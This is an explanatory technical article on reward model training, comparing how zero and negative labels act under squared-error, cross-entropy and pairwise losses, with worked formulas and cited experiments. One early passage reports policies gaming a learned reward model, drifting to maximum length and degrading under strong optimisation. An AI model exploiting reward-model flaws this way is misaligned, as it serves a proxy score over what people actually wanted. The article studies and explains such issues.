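# Zero and negative labels in reward model training: how they shape the preferences a model learns

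## Reward models and the labels they are trained on

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number scoring how good the response is. Developers use these scores to adjust a second system, the policy, so that its responses score higher. The policy is usually a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, but it can be any agent that acts and collects rewards.

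Developers collect good and bad responses, label them, and train the reward model until its scores fit the labels, rather than writing the scoring rule by hand. Problems come mostly from the bad responses, because a response can be bad in many ways and all of them usually get the label 0, or sometimes a negative number. The choice of that number, and of which responses get it, shapes what the reward model prefers.

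### Why developers train a reward model

A program cannot check most of what people ask of a language model. In 2020 the AI company OpenAI wanted a model that summarised posts from the website Reddit, but a "good summary" is hard to define without asking people. OpenAI's *learning to summarize with human feedback* describes how about 80 contractors compared pairs of summaries of the same post and picked the better one. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict their picks, then used it to supply the reward for training a policy by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out responses and shifts towards those that earn more reward. A policy trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) outperformed one with 12 billion that had only learned to imitate summaries written by people.

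The project also exposed a weakness in the method. The contractors tended to like longer summaries, and the policies' summaries drifted to the maximum length allowed. People preferred the summaries from OpenAI's 6.7-billion-parameter model 70% of the time, but 65% after OpenAI controlled for length. When OpenAI optimized a policy too strongly for high reward-model scores, its summaries eventually got worse. A reward model learns to approximate human judgment from a limited set of comparisons, so a policy can learn to produce responses whose scores don't match that judgment.

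The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides it into three steps: training a language model that can follow users' questions, collecting human preferences and fitting a reward model to them, and then optimising the language model against the reward model. RLHF is now used alongside a newer method in which the reward comes from checking answers directly.

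Some developers now use alternatives to the single-number reward model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese model, describes rule-based checks and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, the company replaced conventional reward models with a generative one, a language model that judges responses against a rubric. The policy itself acts as this judge. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), the reports on Kimi K2, GLM-5 and Qwen3 point towards similar uses of rubrics, though developers document the practice only in part. The question of how to label a bad response remains, since an answer checker also has to return some number for it.

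### Two uses of the score

Suppose the prompt is "What is 17 × 24?" and a policy has produced four responses:

- A: "408", which is right
- B: "398", which is wrong
- C: "I am not sure"
- D: a fluent answer to a different question

(No one needs a reward model for this prompt, as a pocket calculator would do. Its merit is that nobody can dispute which response is right.)

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged. The developer draws N responses (four in the example), scores each, and returns the one with the highest score, which will be A if the reward model is sound. Reinforcement learning uses the scores to change the policy. Training makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the model that training started with. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores,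 while reinforcement learning generally also uses their sizes, which is one reason the number given to a bad response matters.

A reward model that is good at one use is not necessarily good at the other. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test much like the example, in which most prompts come with one right response and three wrong ones, so guessing gets 25%. Some of the wrong responses resemble D because they answer a version of the prompt that a language model had slightly altered. The team tested 113 reward models this way and also had each pick the best of 16 responses on seven sets of tasks. The two results were strongly correlated, at 0.87.

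When the team trained policies against 17 reward models with reinforcement learning, test scores were much less informative. Reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. Some high-scoring reward models produced poor policies, mainly those built from a different starting model than the policy's. Ranking responses correctly is therefore necessary for a good training signal, but not sufficient.

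Production systems often combine the two uses. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta improved the models behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta generated several candidate responses to each prompt and added the highest-scoring one to the next round's training examples only if its score also cleared a fixed threshold. It then applied reinforcement learning. Using a fixed threshold assumes that a given score means roughly the same thing from one prompt to the next, and whether it does depends on how the reward model was trained.

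### Three forms of training data

In the oldest and still most common form of label, an annotator compares two responses to the same prompt and marks one as chosen and the other as rejected, without giving either a numerical score. Of the four responses above, an annotator would choose A over B, C or D. The choice between B and C is less clear. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a labeler may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. Such a labeler would choose B ("398") over C ("I am not sure"), while another would choose C for its honesty.

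Annotators also may not be free to decline to pick a winner. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), a dataset from NVIDIA, offered annotators six grades of preference, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", and no option for a tie. They could avoid choosing only by marking "Neither response is valid", which was meant for pairs so bad that picking a winner would be pointless. The pair B and D might well qualify.

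Developers can also label each response on its own, with a 1 or a 0. On questions with a known answer, the label usually records correctness, so A gets 1 and the other three get 0. On a live product, it can record what users did. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) labeled responses from Meta's assistant 1 if the user had reacted with a heart emoji and 0 if not. Only about 0.1% of messages got a heart. A would most likely get a 0 too under this scheme, since few people react to the answer to a multiplication problem with a heart.

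Graded scores keep more detail. Wang and colleagues had annotators rate every response for helpfulness on a five-point scale, encoded as 0 to 4. A would get a 4. The scores for the other three are debatable. D is useless to the person who asked and might get a 0, B at least attempts the sum, and C does no harm.

| Response | Pairs | Binary label for correctness | Graded score, 0 to 4 (one plausible annotator) |
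|---|---|---|---|
| A, "408" | chosen over B, C and D | 1 | 4 |
| B, "398" | rejected against A | 0 | 1 |
| C, "I am not sure" | rejected against A | 0 | 1 |
| D, answer to another question | rejected against A | 0 | 0 |

Developers often treat these forms as interchangeable. Lambert reports in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of the textbook, that the most common practice with graded data is to keep only which response did better. Wang and colleagues converted grades to pairs in early experiments and got comparatively poor reward models. One reason may be that grades miss some preferences. In their data, when two responses had the same helpfulness grade, annotators asked to compare them still agreed on a favourite in 45.5% of cases. B and C, which both have a 1 in the table, could easily be such a pair.

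### The losses

Training adjusts the network to make a loss smaller, the loss being a number that measures how badly the current scores fit the labels. Let r be the score that the reward model gives to a response, always in light of its prompt. For pairs the standard loss is

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

where r_chosen and r_rejected are the scores of the two responses, log is the natural logarithm, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. That value is the model's estimate of the probability that a judge would prefer the chosen response. This is the pairwise loss, or Bradley-Terry loss, after the two statisticians who published the underlying model of comparisons in 1952.

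If A scores 2 and B scores 0, the loss on the pair is 0.13. If both score the same, it is 0.69, and if B scores 2 higher than A, it is 2.13. Scores of 102 and 100 also give 0.13, because the loss depends only on the difference between the scores.

A pointwise loss compares each response's score with that response's own label. For binary labels developers use cross-entropy:

loss = −[t log σ(r) + (1 − t) log(1 − σ(r))]

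Here t is the label, 1 or 0, and σ(r) is the model's estimate of the probability that the label is 1. One of the two terms is always zero. Response B has t = 0, so its loss is 2.13 if the model scores it 2 and 0.13 if the model scores it −2, regardless of the score the model gives A.

For graded labels the usual choice is squared error:

loss = (r − t)²

where t is now the grade. If B has a grade of 1 and the model gives it 3, the loss is 4. Developers also call this regression.

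One product can use more than one of these. Han and colleagues trained their heart-emoji model with cross-entropy and used it alongside a helpfulness model trained on annotators' pairs with the pairwise loss. Nie and colleagues also used both, training with a pairwise loss on annotators' choices and with cross-entropy on signals such as whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes. The source of a label does not determine the loss. As Lambert points out, a developer can take a correct and an incorrect answer to the same problem, call them chosen and rejected, and train with the pairwise loss as if an annotator had compared them.

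The terms "pointwise" and "pairwise" can mislead readers of this literature because they can describe a reward model's output rather than its training loss, and the meaning of a zero label depends on the loss. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, calls a model pointwise if it scores one response and pairwise if it judges between two. Nie and colleagues follow the same usage, calling their preference model "pointwise" even though it is trained with the pairwise loss given above.

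Wang and colleagues had both grades and preferences for the same responses, so they could compare the two forms of data fairly. They trained on each, from the same 70-billion-parameter starting model, and measured how often the result ranked a good response above a bad one on RewardBench, the predecessor of the test by Malik and colleagues. Regression on helpfulness grades scored 93.0, and the plain pairwise loss scored 91.5. Giving more weight to pairs with a strong preference raised the pairwise score to 92.7, and starting this weighted training from the regression model raised it to 93.7.

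The gaps are small, and they come from a single starting model. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) repeated the comparison on the same data with many starting models and found that regression did much better. Part of that lead may arise because Wang and colleagues discarded the 22% of pairs on which the annotators' preferences averaged to zero, whereas grades can record that two responses are equally good.

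### One number for three responses

In the table's binary column, B, C and D are all labeled 0, which there means "not correct" and is true of all three. But a developer could have labeled any of them 0 for other reasons, and existing datasets contain several. In the outcome labels that Lambert describes, which judge a whole answer, 0 means incorrect. In the step labels from the same chapter, which judge each reasoning step, incorrect is −1 and 0 means neutral. A developer who applied that convention to whole answers would give B a −1 and might well keep the 0 for C. In Han and colleagues' data, a 0 mostly means that a user read the message and moved on, which is hardly a judgment.

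None of this reaches the reward model, because the loss takes in only the prompt, the response and the label. If C gets a 0, the loss and the adjustment to the network are the same whether an annotator thought it was a failure, an annotator thought it was neither good nor bad, or nobody looked at it.

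## What a zero or negative label means under each training loss

How a label changes a response's score depends on the training loss. Training moves the score toward the value that minimizes the average loss on that response, so we can determine the effect of a label of 0 by finding that value.

The loss has to be averaged because the same response can get different labels when annotators disagree or users react differently to the same message. Let p be the probability that a response gets the good label. For the answer "398", which is checked with a calculator, p is 0. For a typical message in the heart-emoji data of Han and colleagues, p is about 0.001.

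### Squared error

Suppose a developer gives bad responses the label a and good ones the label b. The average squared error on a response with score r is

p(r − b)² + (1 − p)(r − a)²

The slope of this expression in r is 2(r − pb − (1 − p)a), which is zero at

r = a + (b − a)p

The best score for a response is the average of the labels it would get. If a fraction p of annotators call the response good, that average is p with labels 0 and 1, and 2p − 1 with labels −1 and +1. A response that 70% of annotators call good scores 0.7 on the first scale and 0.4 on the second, and one that 40% call good scores 0.4 and −0.2. The second scale is a stretched and shifted copy of the first, so replacing every 0 with −1 keeps the ranking the same and does not make the reward model penalize bad responses more heavily.

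The meaning of a score of zero depends on the labels. With labels 0 and 1, a response should score zero only if no annotator would call it good, whereas with −1 and +1 it should score zero if half of them would.

The equivalence also holds only once training has converged. The gradient of the loss with respect to a score r is 2(r − t), where t is the label. If a new network's scores start near 0, a bad response labeled 0 initially produces almost no gradient, while one labeled −1 produces a gradient about as large as that of a good response labeled +1. The choice of label could therefore affect the results if a developer stops training early.

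The equivalence fails with a third label value, because the ranking depends on the number chosen for the middle label. Suppose right answers get +1, wrong answers get −1 and "I am not sure" gets 0. An answer that annotators call right half the time and wrong half the time ties with "I am not sure". If the developer changes the middle label to −0.5, "I am not sure" ranks below that answer.

### Cross-entropy

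With cross-entropy the label is a target for σ(r), the model's estimated probability, and not for the score r. The average loss is

−[p log σ(r) + (1 − p) log(1 − σ(r))]

and its slope in r is σ(r) − p. The slope is zero when σ(r) = p, which means

r = log(p / (1 − p))

The score is the log-odds of the good label, so a score of 0 means even odds, even though the label 0 means "bad".

| Probability p of the good label | Best score, squared error, labels 0 and 1 | Best score, squared error, labels −1 and +1 | Best score, cross-entropy |
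|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.8 | −2.20 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.98 | −4.60 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | −0.998 | −6.91 |
| 0 | 0 | −1 | none (falls without limit) |

All three columns rank the responses in the same order, so best-of-N sampling would pick the same response with any of them, but the gaps between scores differ. Under squared error, a response with a one-in-a-hundred chance scores almost the same as one with a one-in-a-thousand chance, while under cross-entropy their scores are 2.3 apart.

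The last row matters for answers that a program has checked. If "398" always gets the label 0, its loss is log(1 + e^r), which shrinks as the score r falls but never reaches zero. The loss is 0.049 at r = −3 and 0.0025 at r = −6. Training therefore keeps pushing the score down, though more and more weakly, until the developer stops or a penalty on large weights balances the push. If one wrong answer ends at −6 and another at −9, the second isn't necessarily worse, as it may just have been easier for the network to recognise.

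Bad responses often far outnumber good ones, and developers commonly correct for this by giving the rarer class more weight. If each good example counts w times, the best score becomes

r = log w + log(p / (1 − p))

Every score moves up by log w and the ranking stays put. In the heart-emoji data a message with the average chance of a heart would score about −6.9. If the developer weighted the hearts so that both classes counted equally, the same message would score about 0. The sign of such a score reflects the developer's weighting as much as the users' reactions. The shift is constant only if the weights are the same for every prompt. A developer who discards more of the negatives on some prompts than on others moves each prompt's scores by a different amount. (Under squared error with labels 0 and 1, weighting bends the scale instead of shifting it: the best score becomes wp / (wp + 1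 − p), which still preserves the order.)

### The pairwise loss

Under the pairwise loss, a response has no label of its own and is only the preferred or the rejected response in a pair. Lambert gives the original form of the Bradley-Terry model, in which each item has a positive strength and the probability that it beats another is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. The reward model's scores are the logarithms of these strengths. Adding the same number to both scores leaves the loss unchanged, as with the scores of 102 and 100 earlier.

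The added number can be different for every prompt. Let c(x) be any function of the prompt x, and add it to the score of every response y:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)

For two responses to the same prompt,

r′(x, y₁) − r′(x, y₂) = r(x, y₁) + c(x) − r(x, y₂) − c(x) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

The loss depends only on this difference, so it is the same for r and r′ on every pair. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, states this as a formal proposition. No amount of same-prompt comparison data can therefore distinguish the two reward models.

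"Rejected" therefore means "worse than its partner". An annotator would reject the earlier answer "398" when it is paired with the correct "408", but may well choose it over a fluent answer to some other question. Neither label records that "398" is wrong. On another prompt, both responses might be excellent, and one would still have to be rejected. A negative score from a reward model trained this way therefore does not show that the response is bad.

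The loss does determine the gap between two scores. If three in four judges prefer the first response, the best gap is log 3, or about 1.1. If every judge prefers it, no finite gap is best. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Generalized Preference Optimization* that when a model can separate all the chosen responses from the rejected ones, this loss pushes the gaps toward infinity. A squared loss on the gap, with a fixed target, avoids this. Its scores recover a different quantity, how often a response would beat a randomly drawn rival, up to a constant.

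*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) shows that squared error against individual ratings, however, penalises any c(x) that moves a prompt's average score away from its average rating. In support of a method that trains with both kinds of loss, *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) proves that accurate individual scores also guarantee accurate predictions for pairs. The converse fails because c(x) can shift all of a prompt's scores without changing the predictions for pairs.

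A trained network still ends up with some value of c(x), and that value can be informative. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this on 378 prompts with four human-rated responses each. They pooled all the responses, kept the 30% that a reward model scored highest, and averaged their helpfulness ratings. They then subtracted from each score the reward model's average score for twelve other responses to the same prompt. This largely removes the prompt's own level without changing the ranking within any prompt.

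The average rating of the kept responses fell by 0.15 to 0.33 points, on a scale from 0 to 4, for three public reward models trained on pairs, and by 0.07 to 0.15 for three trained on individual ratings. So the pair-trained models had learned something about which prompts had good responses, although their loss didn't require it. This is likely because the same network scores every response. If it has learned from many pairs that rude responses lose, it will give low scores to both responses when both are rude.

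It is less certain that adjusting the scores helps in practice. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained some policies on data filtered by the original scores and others on data filtered by the adjusted scores, and their judges found no difference between them.

### Turning right and wrong into pairs

When a developer pairs each right response with each wrong one, a prompt with k right responses out of n yields k(n − k) pairs. If a prompt has four responses, one right response gives three pairs, and two right responses give four pairs. A prompt whose responses are all wrong or all right gives no pairs.

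This can remove a large part of a dataset. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski generated six responses to each of 541 prompts from IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can check. All six responses passed the strict check on 218 prompts, and all six failed on 54. They used these responses for evaluation, but a developer who wanted to turn them into training pairs could form none from those 272 prompts, about half of the total. The discarded data would include 324 responses labeled 0, which cross-entropy could have used.

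For the remaining prompts, the pairs preserve more than one might expect. Suppose two responses have probabilities p₁ and p₂ of getting the good label, independently of each other. A pair arises only when the labels differ. The first response is the chosen one with probability p₁(1 − p₂), and the second with probability p₂(1 − p₁). The best gap under the pairwise loss is the logarithm of the ratio of the two:

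r₁ − r₂ = log(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − log(p₂ / (1 − p₂))

This is the same gap that minimizes cross-entropy on the single labels. Converting the labels to pairs keeps the gaps between responses to the same prompt but discards how good those responses are overall.

Whether this hurts depends on how the scores are used. Best-of-N sampling compares responses to one prompt, so c(x) cancels. In reinforcement learning with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, c(x) does not change which policy is best, because it depends only on the prompt. But a fixed threshold of the kind Meta used for its AI characters applies the same cutoff to scores from different prompts, so c(x) can change which responses pass.

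Leaving out the all-wrong prompts may cause a second problem that no choice of c(x) fixes. These prompts are the hardest for the policy, and the reward model never trains on the policy's mistakes on them. If the policy later starts to get some of them right, the reward model has to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones on material unlike its training data.

Human-labeled pairs similarly omit cases where both responses are bad. Wang and colleagues left out every annotation that marked both responses as invalid, because a loss that requires a winner can't represent that judgment.

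### How hard each loss pushes a bad response down

At each training step, the push on a score is the slope of the loss with respect to that score. For the rejected response in a pair, the slope is 1 − σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). For a response labeled 0, the slope is σ(r) under cross-entropy and 2r under squared error. The table applies these formulas to A ("408") and B ("398").

| Score of A | Score of B | Push on B, pairwise | Push on B, cross-entropy with label 0 | Push on B, squared error with label 0 |
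|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.27 down | 0.73 down | 2 down |
| 2 | −3 | 0.007 down | 0.05 down | 6 up |
| −3 | −4 | 0.27 down | 0.02 down | 8 up |

In the first row, the reward model already ranks A above B, so the pairwise loss produces only a modest correction. Cross-entropy doesn't depend on A's score. B's score of 1 corresponds to a 73% estimated probability that B is right, but B is labeled wrong, so the push is strong. In the second row, A already scores far above B and both pushes are small, though the one from cross-entropy is about seven times as large. In the third row, cross-entropy pushes only weakly on B, while the pairwise loss pushes as hard as in the first row because the gap between the scores is the same.

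Squared error instead treats the label as a target value. If a wrong answer is labeled 0 and its score has fallen to −3, training pushes the score back up toward 0. Raising a wrong answer's score is odd, but it keeps scores from becoming extreme.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the shrinking pairwise push as built-in hard-example mining, because training concentrates on the pairs the model has not yet learned. The push is 0.5 when the two scores are tied and rises towards 1 as the model more confidently ranks the pair against its label, so the paper is not quite right when it says that pairs with similar scores get the largest pushes. A good model ranks a mislabelled pair against its label, so the push from that pair stays close to 1.

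The losses also differ in how they affect features that responses share, such as the topic or the wording of the prompt. The pairwise loss raises A's score by as much as it lowers B's, so its effect on shared features largely cancels. Under cross-entropy, the effect cancels only if the prompt's good and bad labels balance. If every response to a prompt is labeled zero, training also lowers the scores of responses to similar prompts, and the reward model learns which prompts are hard as well as which answers are wrong.

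### Giving rejected responses the label zero

A developer can also split each preference pair into two separate training examples, labeling the chosen response 1 and the rejected one 0. Sun, Shen and Ton argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) that training on these single responses is a sound alternative to the pairwise loss.

Order consistency is the modest requirement that a reward model put any two responses in the same order as the true reward does. Best-of-N sampling needs only this. The pairwise loss also trains the model to get the probability of each preference right. An ordinary classifier trained on the split pairs might be enough for order consistency.

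The label 0 now means "lost a comparison", and p is the probability of winning one. By the result for cross-entropy, the classifier's best score is therefore the log-odds that the response beats a randomly drawn opponent. Sun and colleagues relate this to the Bradley-Terry score. Let uᵢ be the strength of response i, rᵢ = log uᵢ its score, and ū the average strength of its opponents. The probability of winning is the average of uᵢ / (uᵢ + uⱼ) over opponents j. As a function of uⱼ this expression is convex (its graph curves upwards), so its average is at least its value at the average opponent, uᵢ / (uᵢ + ū). Converting both sides to log-odds gives

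classifier's score ≥ rᵢ − log ū

A stronger response wins more often against any given set of opponents, so the scores correctly rank responses that faced the same opponents. The bound alone would not guarantee this. When the opponents are other answers to the same prompt, the ranking is correct within each prompt but can be wrong between prompts. For example, a mediocre answer gets a high score if the other answers to its prompt are all terrible, because it wins most of its comparisons.

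To compare the two approaches, Sun and colleagues ran more than 12,000 experiments. They generated responses with six language models (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, each with and without extra fine-tuning) on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets. They used an existing reward model in place of human annotators and added errors to its labels, more often when two responses were close in quality. The error rate ranged from 5% to 38%. To test each trained reward model, they used it to pick the best of 500 responses, then scored its pick with the existing reward model.

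With fewer than 10% wrong labels, the pairwise loss did better than the classifiers. As the error rate rose, the classifiers' performance fell less, and they overtook the pairwise loss. At the default annotator quality, the classifiers also did better at every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons.

Sun and colleagues also let the annotator compare responses to different prompts, which produced better reward models than comparing responses to the same prompt. Their explanation is that two answers to one prompt from one model are often about equally good, so annotators frequently mislabel them, while answers to different prompts differ more in quality. The experiments fit this explanation. When they paired the two middle-ranked responses out of ten, same-prompt training often produced reward models that were of little use, and comparing across prompts helped a great deal. It helped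 much less when they paired the best response with the worst.

Comparisons across prompts also remove most of the freedom described earlier. If the two responses answer different prompts, c(x₁) and c(x₂) no longer cancel, and enough such comparisons leave only one constant undetermined for the whole model. These comparisons may be hard to collect from people, however. The simulated annotator only had to compare two numbers, while a person might have to judge whether a poem answers its prompt better than a proof answers a different one.

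### Evidence from larger reward models

Sun and colleagues trained small networks and decision trees on top of a fixed language model. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) got the opposite result in *Skywork-Reward*, when they trained all of a 27-billion-parameter model. They used about 80,000 pairs and compared eight losses on RewardBench. The pairwise loss scored highest at 93.8. Six variants that also use the difference between the two responses' scores got 92.3 to 93.7. Cross-entropy, with chosen responses labeled 1 and rejected ones labeled 0, scored lowest at 87.6.

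| Loss | Average | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | 93.8 | 95.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 96.1 |
| Cross-entropy | 87.6 | 74.9 | 87.3 | 94.0 | 94.5 |

Most of the deficit comes from ordinary conversation, where cross-entropy lost 21 points. On safety, it had the best score of all eight losses. Liu and colleagues do not identify the cause, but the way they built their data suggests one. For most of the pairs, a language model wrote five responses to a prompt and another reward model scored them. The highest-scoring response became "chosen" and the lowest-scoring became "rejected". The worst of five responses from a strong model is often still decent, but cross-entropy trains the reward model to treat it as bad. In the safety data, a rejected response either complies with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. It is bad regardless of the response it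 is paired with, so the label 0 is accurate.

Label noise may also contribute. A reward model labels consistently, which would put much of this data in the low-error range where Sun and colleagues also found that the pairwise loss performed better. The comparison is limited because Liu and colleagues report a single score for each loss, and about 5,000 of their training prompts may have overlapped with the test. However, any overlap would have affected all eight losses, so it is unlikely to explain a six-point gap.

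In a smaller test with five repetitions per setting, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained Qwen3 models on 6,667 of the pairs that Wang and colleagues had collected. One version used squared error, with a target of 1 for the chosen response and 0 for the rejected one. At 1.7 billion parameters, this version ranked 75.3% of held-out pairs correctly, slightly better than training on the full ratings or with the pairwise loss, neither of which passed 74.8%. At 0.6 billion parameters, the 0/1 version did worse, with 65.0% against 68.6%. Simple 0/1 targets from pairs are evidently not always as harmful as they were in *Skywork-Reward*, though they helped slightly at one model size and hurt at the other.

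With these targets, every pair contributes one 1 and one 0, so the average label is 0.5 on every prompt, however good or bad its responses are. Squared error on these labels therefore trains the model to give every prompt the same average score, whereas the pairwise loss leaves that average unconstrained. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model trained this way, only 13% of the variation in scores was between prompts, the lowest share of any version at that size.

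The same researchers also measured what a prompt's level is worth in training. For a group of responses to one prompt, the squared error splits into two parts:

average of (r − h)² = average of (e − ē)² + (r̄ − h̄)²

Here h is the human rating, e = r − h is the error, and a bar marks the average over the group. The first part depends only on differences between responses to the same prompt, as a pairwise loss does. The second part compares the prompt's average score with its average rating. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained models with both parts, with the first part alone, and with the average ratings shuffled among prompts.

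At 1.7 billion parameters, the model trained on only the first part of the loss ranked more pairs correctly than the model trained on both parts (76.1% against 75.3%). But when the researchers kept the top 30% of responses across all prompts, the responses it selected were rated 0.118 points lower on average. Shuffling the averages lowered the ratings by about as much, and the smaller models showed the same pattern, so the gain comes from the correct averages and not merely from having a second term in the loss. In a separate comparison on the pairs from Wang and colleagues, regression on ratings beat the pairwise loss by 0.18 points on the same kind of selection.

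A reward model can therefore have high pair accuracy and still be poor at comparing prompts. RewardBench-style benchmarks, including the one used for the *Skywork-Reward* comparison, do not test for this.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, ask when a developer who already has a numerical label for every response should train on pairs instead. They assume that the true reward is the sum of a part the reward model can represent and a part that depends only on the prompt, which the model may be unable to represent. A model trained with a pointwise loss has to fit the sum, and errors in fitting the second part can distort the first. Taking differences between responses to the same prompt removes the second part but also discards information. If most of the responses to a prompt are equally good, their differences are mostly noise, while the model can still learn from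 their absolute labels.

For linear reward models, Lee and colleagues prove error bounds under which neither the pointwise nor the pairwise loss is always better. In a simulation with no prompt-only part and few informative comparisons, the pointwise loss did better. The pairwise loss did better once they made the prompt-only part large enough.

They then tried both on real responses. They drew 1,000 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a small Llama model, took the labels from three existing reward models, and trained linear scorers on the language model's internal representations. They measured how much reward is lost by picking the response the scorer rates highest instead of the truly best one. With 64 or more labeled responses per prompt, the pairwise loss did significantly better for all three sources of labels, and with 512 it cut the lost reward by 10% to 24%. With fewer than 64,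 it had no such consistent advantage.

Both of their main losses are squared errors on graded labels, so the results apply only loosely to right-or-wrong labels and the Bradley-Terry loss. Their closest test of that setting is an experiment on mathematical reasoning, in which a version trained on binary preferences led to more correct final answers than pointwise regression. The dependence on the number of responses may still help explain why regression did slightly better for Wang and colleagues, who had only two responses per prompt, far below the range where pairing consistently did better.

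## Fixing the point that zero stands for

The pairwise loss doesn't determine what a score of zero means. That doesn't matter for best-of-N sampling, but it does matter for a fixed threshold like Meta's and for picking the best responses from a pool that covers many prompts. A rule such as "the average harm score must stay below zero" also makes sense only if zero is the score at which harm begins.

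Combining reward models raises the same problem. Some developers train several and use the lowest or the median score, so that one model's mistake has less effect. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) points out that these statistics are meaningless if each model adds a different constant to its scores for the prompt. Suppose one model gives "408" and "398" scores of 2 and 0, and another gives them 12 and 10. Both prefer "408" by 2 points, but the lowest score always comes from the first model, so the second has no influence.

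An anchor is anything in training that determines how good a response must be to score zero. Some anchors set only one constant for the whole reward model, while others tie zero to a judgment about each response.

### Shifting the scores after training

The simplest way to fix the zero point is to subtract a constant from the scores at the end. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) describes agents that learned video games from people's comparisons of clips lasting under two seconds. Every 100,000 steps of play, the researchers rescaled the reward model's scores to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.05 over the clips collected so far for annotation, so zero meant the average score of those clips. They did this mainly to control the scale, because reinforcement learning was very sensitive to it.

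After training the reward model for its summarization work, OpenAI shifted the scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0. In 2022 it did the same for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, using responses that its labelers had written. A positive score then means, roughly, that the output is better than what a person wrote.

This holds only on average across prompts. If the human summaries of two posts score 5 and −5, their average is already 0, so the shift changes nothing. A new summary with a score of 3 would then be worse than the human one for the first post but much better for the second.

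Comparing responses to the same prompt removes this problem. *RRC* (2026) describes a method that has a generative reward model compare each new response with a small set of anchor responses to its prompt:

reward = α × (number of anchor responses it beats)

Here α is a fixed scaling factor, and zero means "lost to every anchor". The anchors come from a fixed reference policy. If they came from the policy in training, the standard would rise as the policy improved. Zero still depends on how good the anchors are. On a hard problem where every anchor is wrong, a slightly better wrong answer could earn the full reward.

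### Penalties that centre the scores

A developer can also build the shift into training. *Helping or Herding?* adds a penalty to the pairwise loss for each pair:

η (r_chosen + r_rejected)²

where η is a small positive number. The pairwise loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so training can keep the gap and move the midpoint to zero. A pair with a gap of 2 ends up at +1 and −1. If a prompt has several responses and training uses every pair of them, the penalty is smallest when their average score is zero.

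This makes an ensemble's scores comparable by giving every prompt the same average score. Two excellent essays with a gap of 2 get +1 and −1, and so do the answers "408" and "398" if their gap is 2. A negative score therefore doesn't mean that a response is bad. A strong penalty would also suppress whatever the network had learned about which prompts have good responses, much as the 0/1 targets did in Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's experiments. A strong penalty is therefore a poor choice for a developer who wants to apply a threshold.

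The penalty is now a standard option in training software. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes it as off by default and uses a weight of 0.01 in its example. EasyDeL, another training library, lists a default weight of 0.1. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) uses a centring term in an ensemble and measures uncertainty by how much the ensemble's members disagree. Without the term, the members' scores could drift to different levels, which would look like disagreement about the responses.

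Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, penalize the average over a whole batch (the group of examples used in one training step) instead of each pair:

λ × (average score of all responses in the batch)²

They call this batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization. One prompt's scores can now stay high if another's are low. For random batches of B pairs, the expected penalty is proportional to

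(overall average score)² + (variance of the pair midpoints) / B

so with large batches it mainly fixes one constant for the whole model and pulls only weakly on the level of each prompt.

Hong and colleagues used the penalty more to improve robustness than to give zero a meaning. They argue that the pairwise loss causes the lengths of the network's internal vectors to vary too widely, which makes the network less accurate on unfamiliar data, and that the penalty restrains extreme scores. The claim about extreme scores is doubtful. In their formula, the penalty's gradient for each response is proportional to that response's own score, but differentiating the penalty gives a gradient proportional to the batch average. This gradient is the same for every response, so scores of +50 and −50 cancel and incur no penalty.

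The method changed what the reward models learned. In a controlled test, Hong and colleagues trained reward models on 51,200 comparisons labeled by an existing reward model, and tested them on familiar and new prompts, with responses from familiar and new language models. The penalized models agreed most closely with the labeling model in all four combinations. For a more realistic test, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the *Skywork-Reward* data and measured its accuracy on RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of right and wrong responses.

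| Weight λ of the penalty | Hard pairs | Normal pairs | Easy pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8 | 74.0 | 88.4 | 70.1 |
| 0.0001 | 47.9 | 74.3 | 87.4 | 69.9 |
| 0.001 | 52.1 | 73.5 | 85.0 | 70.2 |
| 0.01 | 55.7 | 72.5 | 81.9 | 70.0 |

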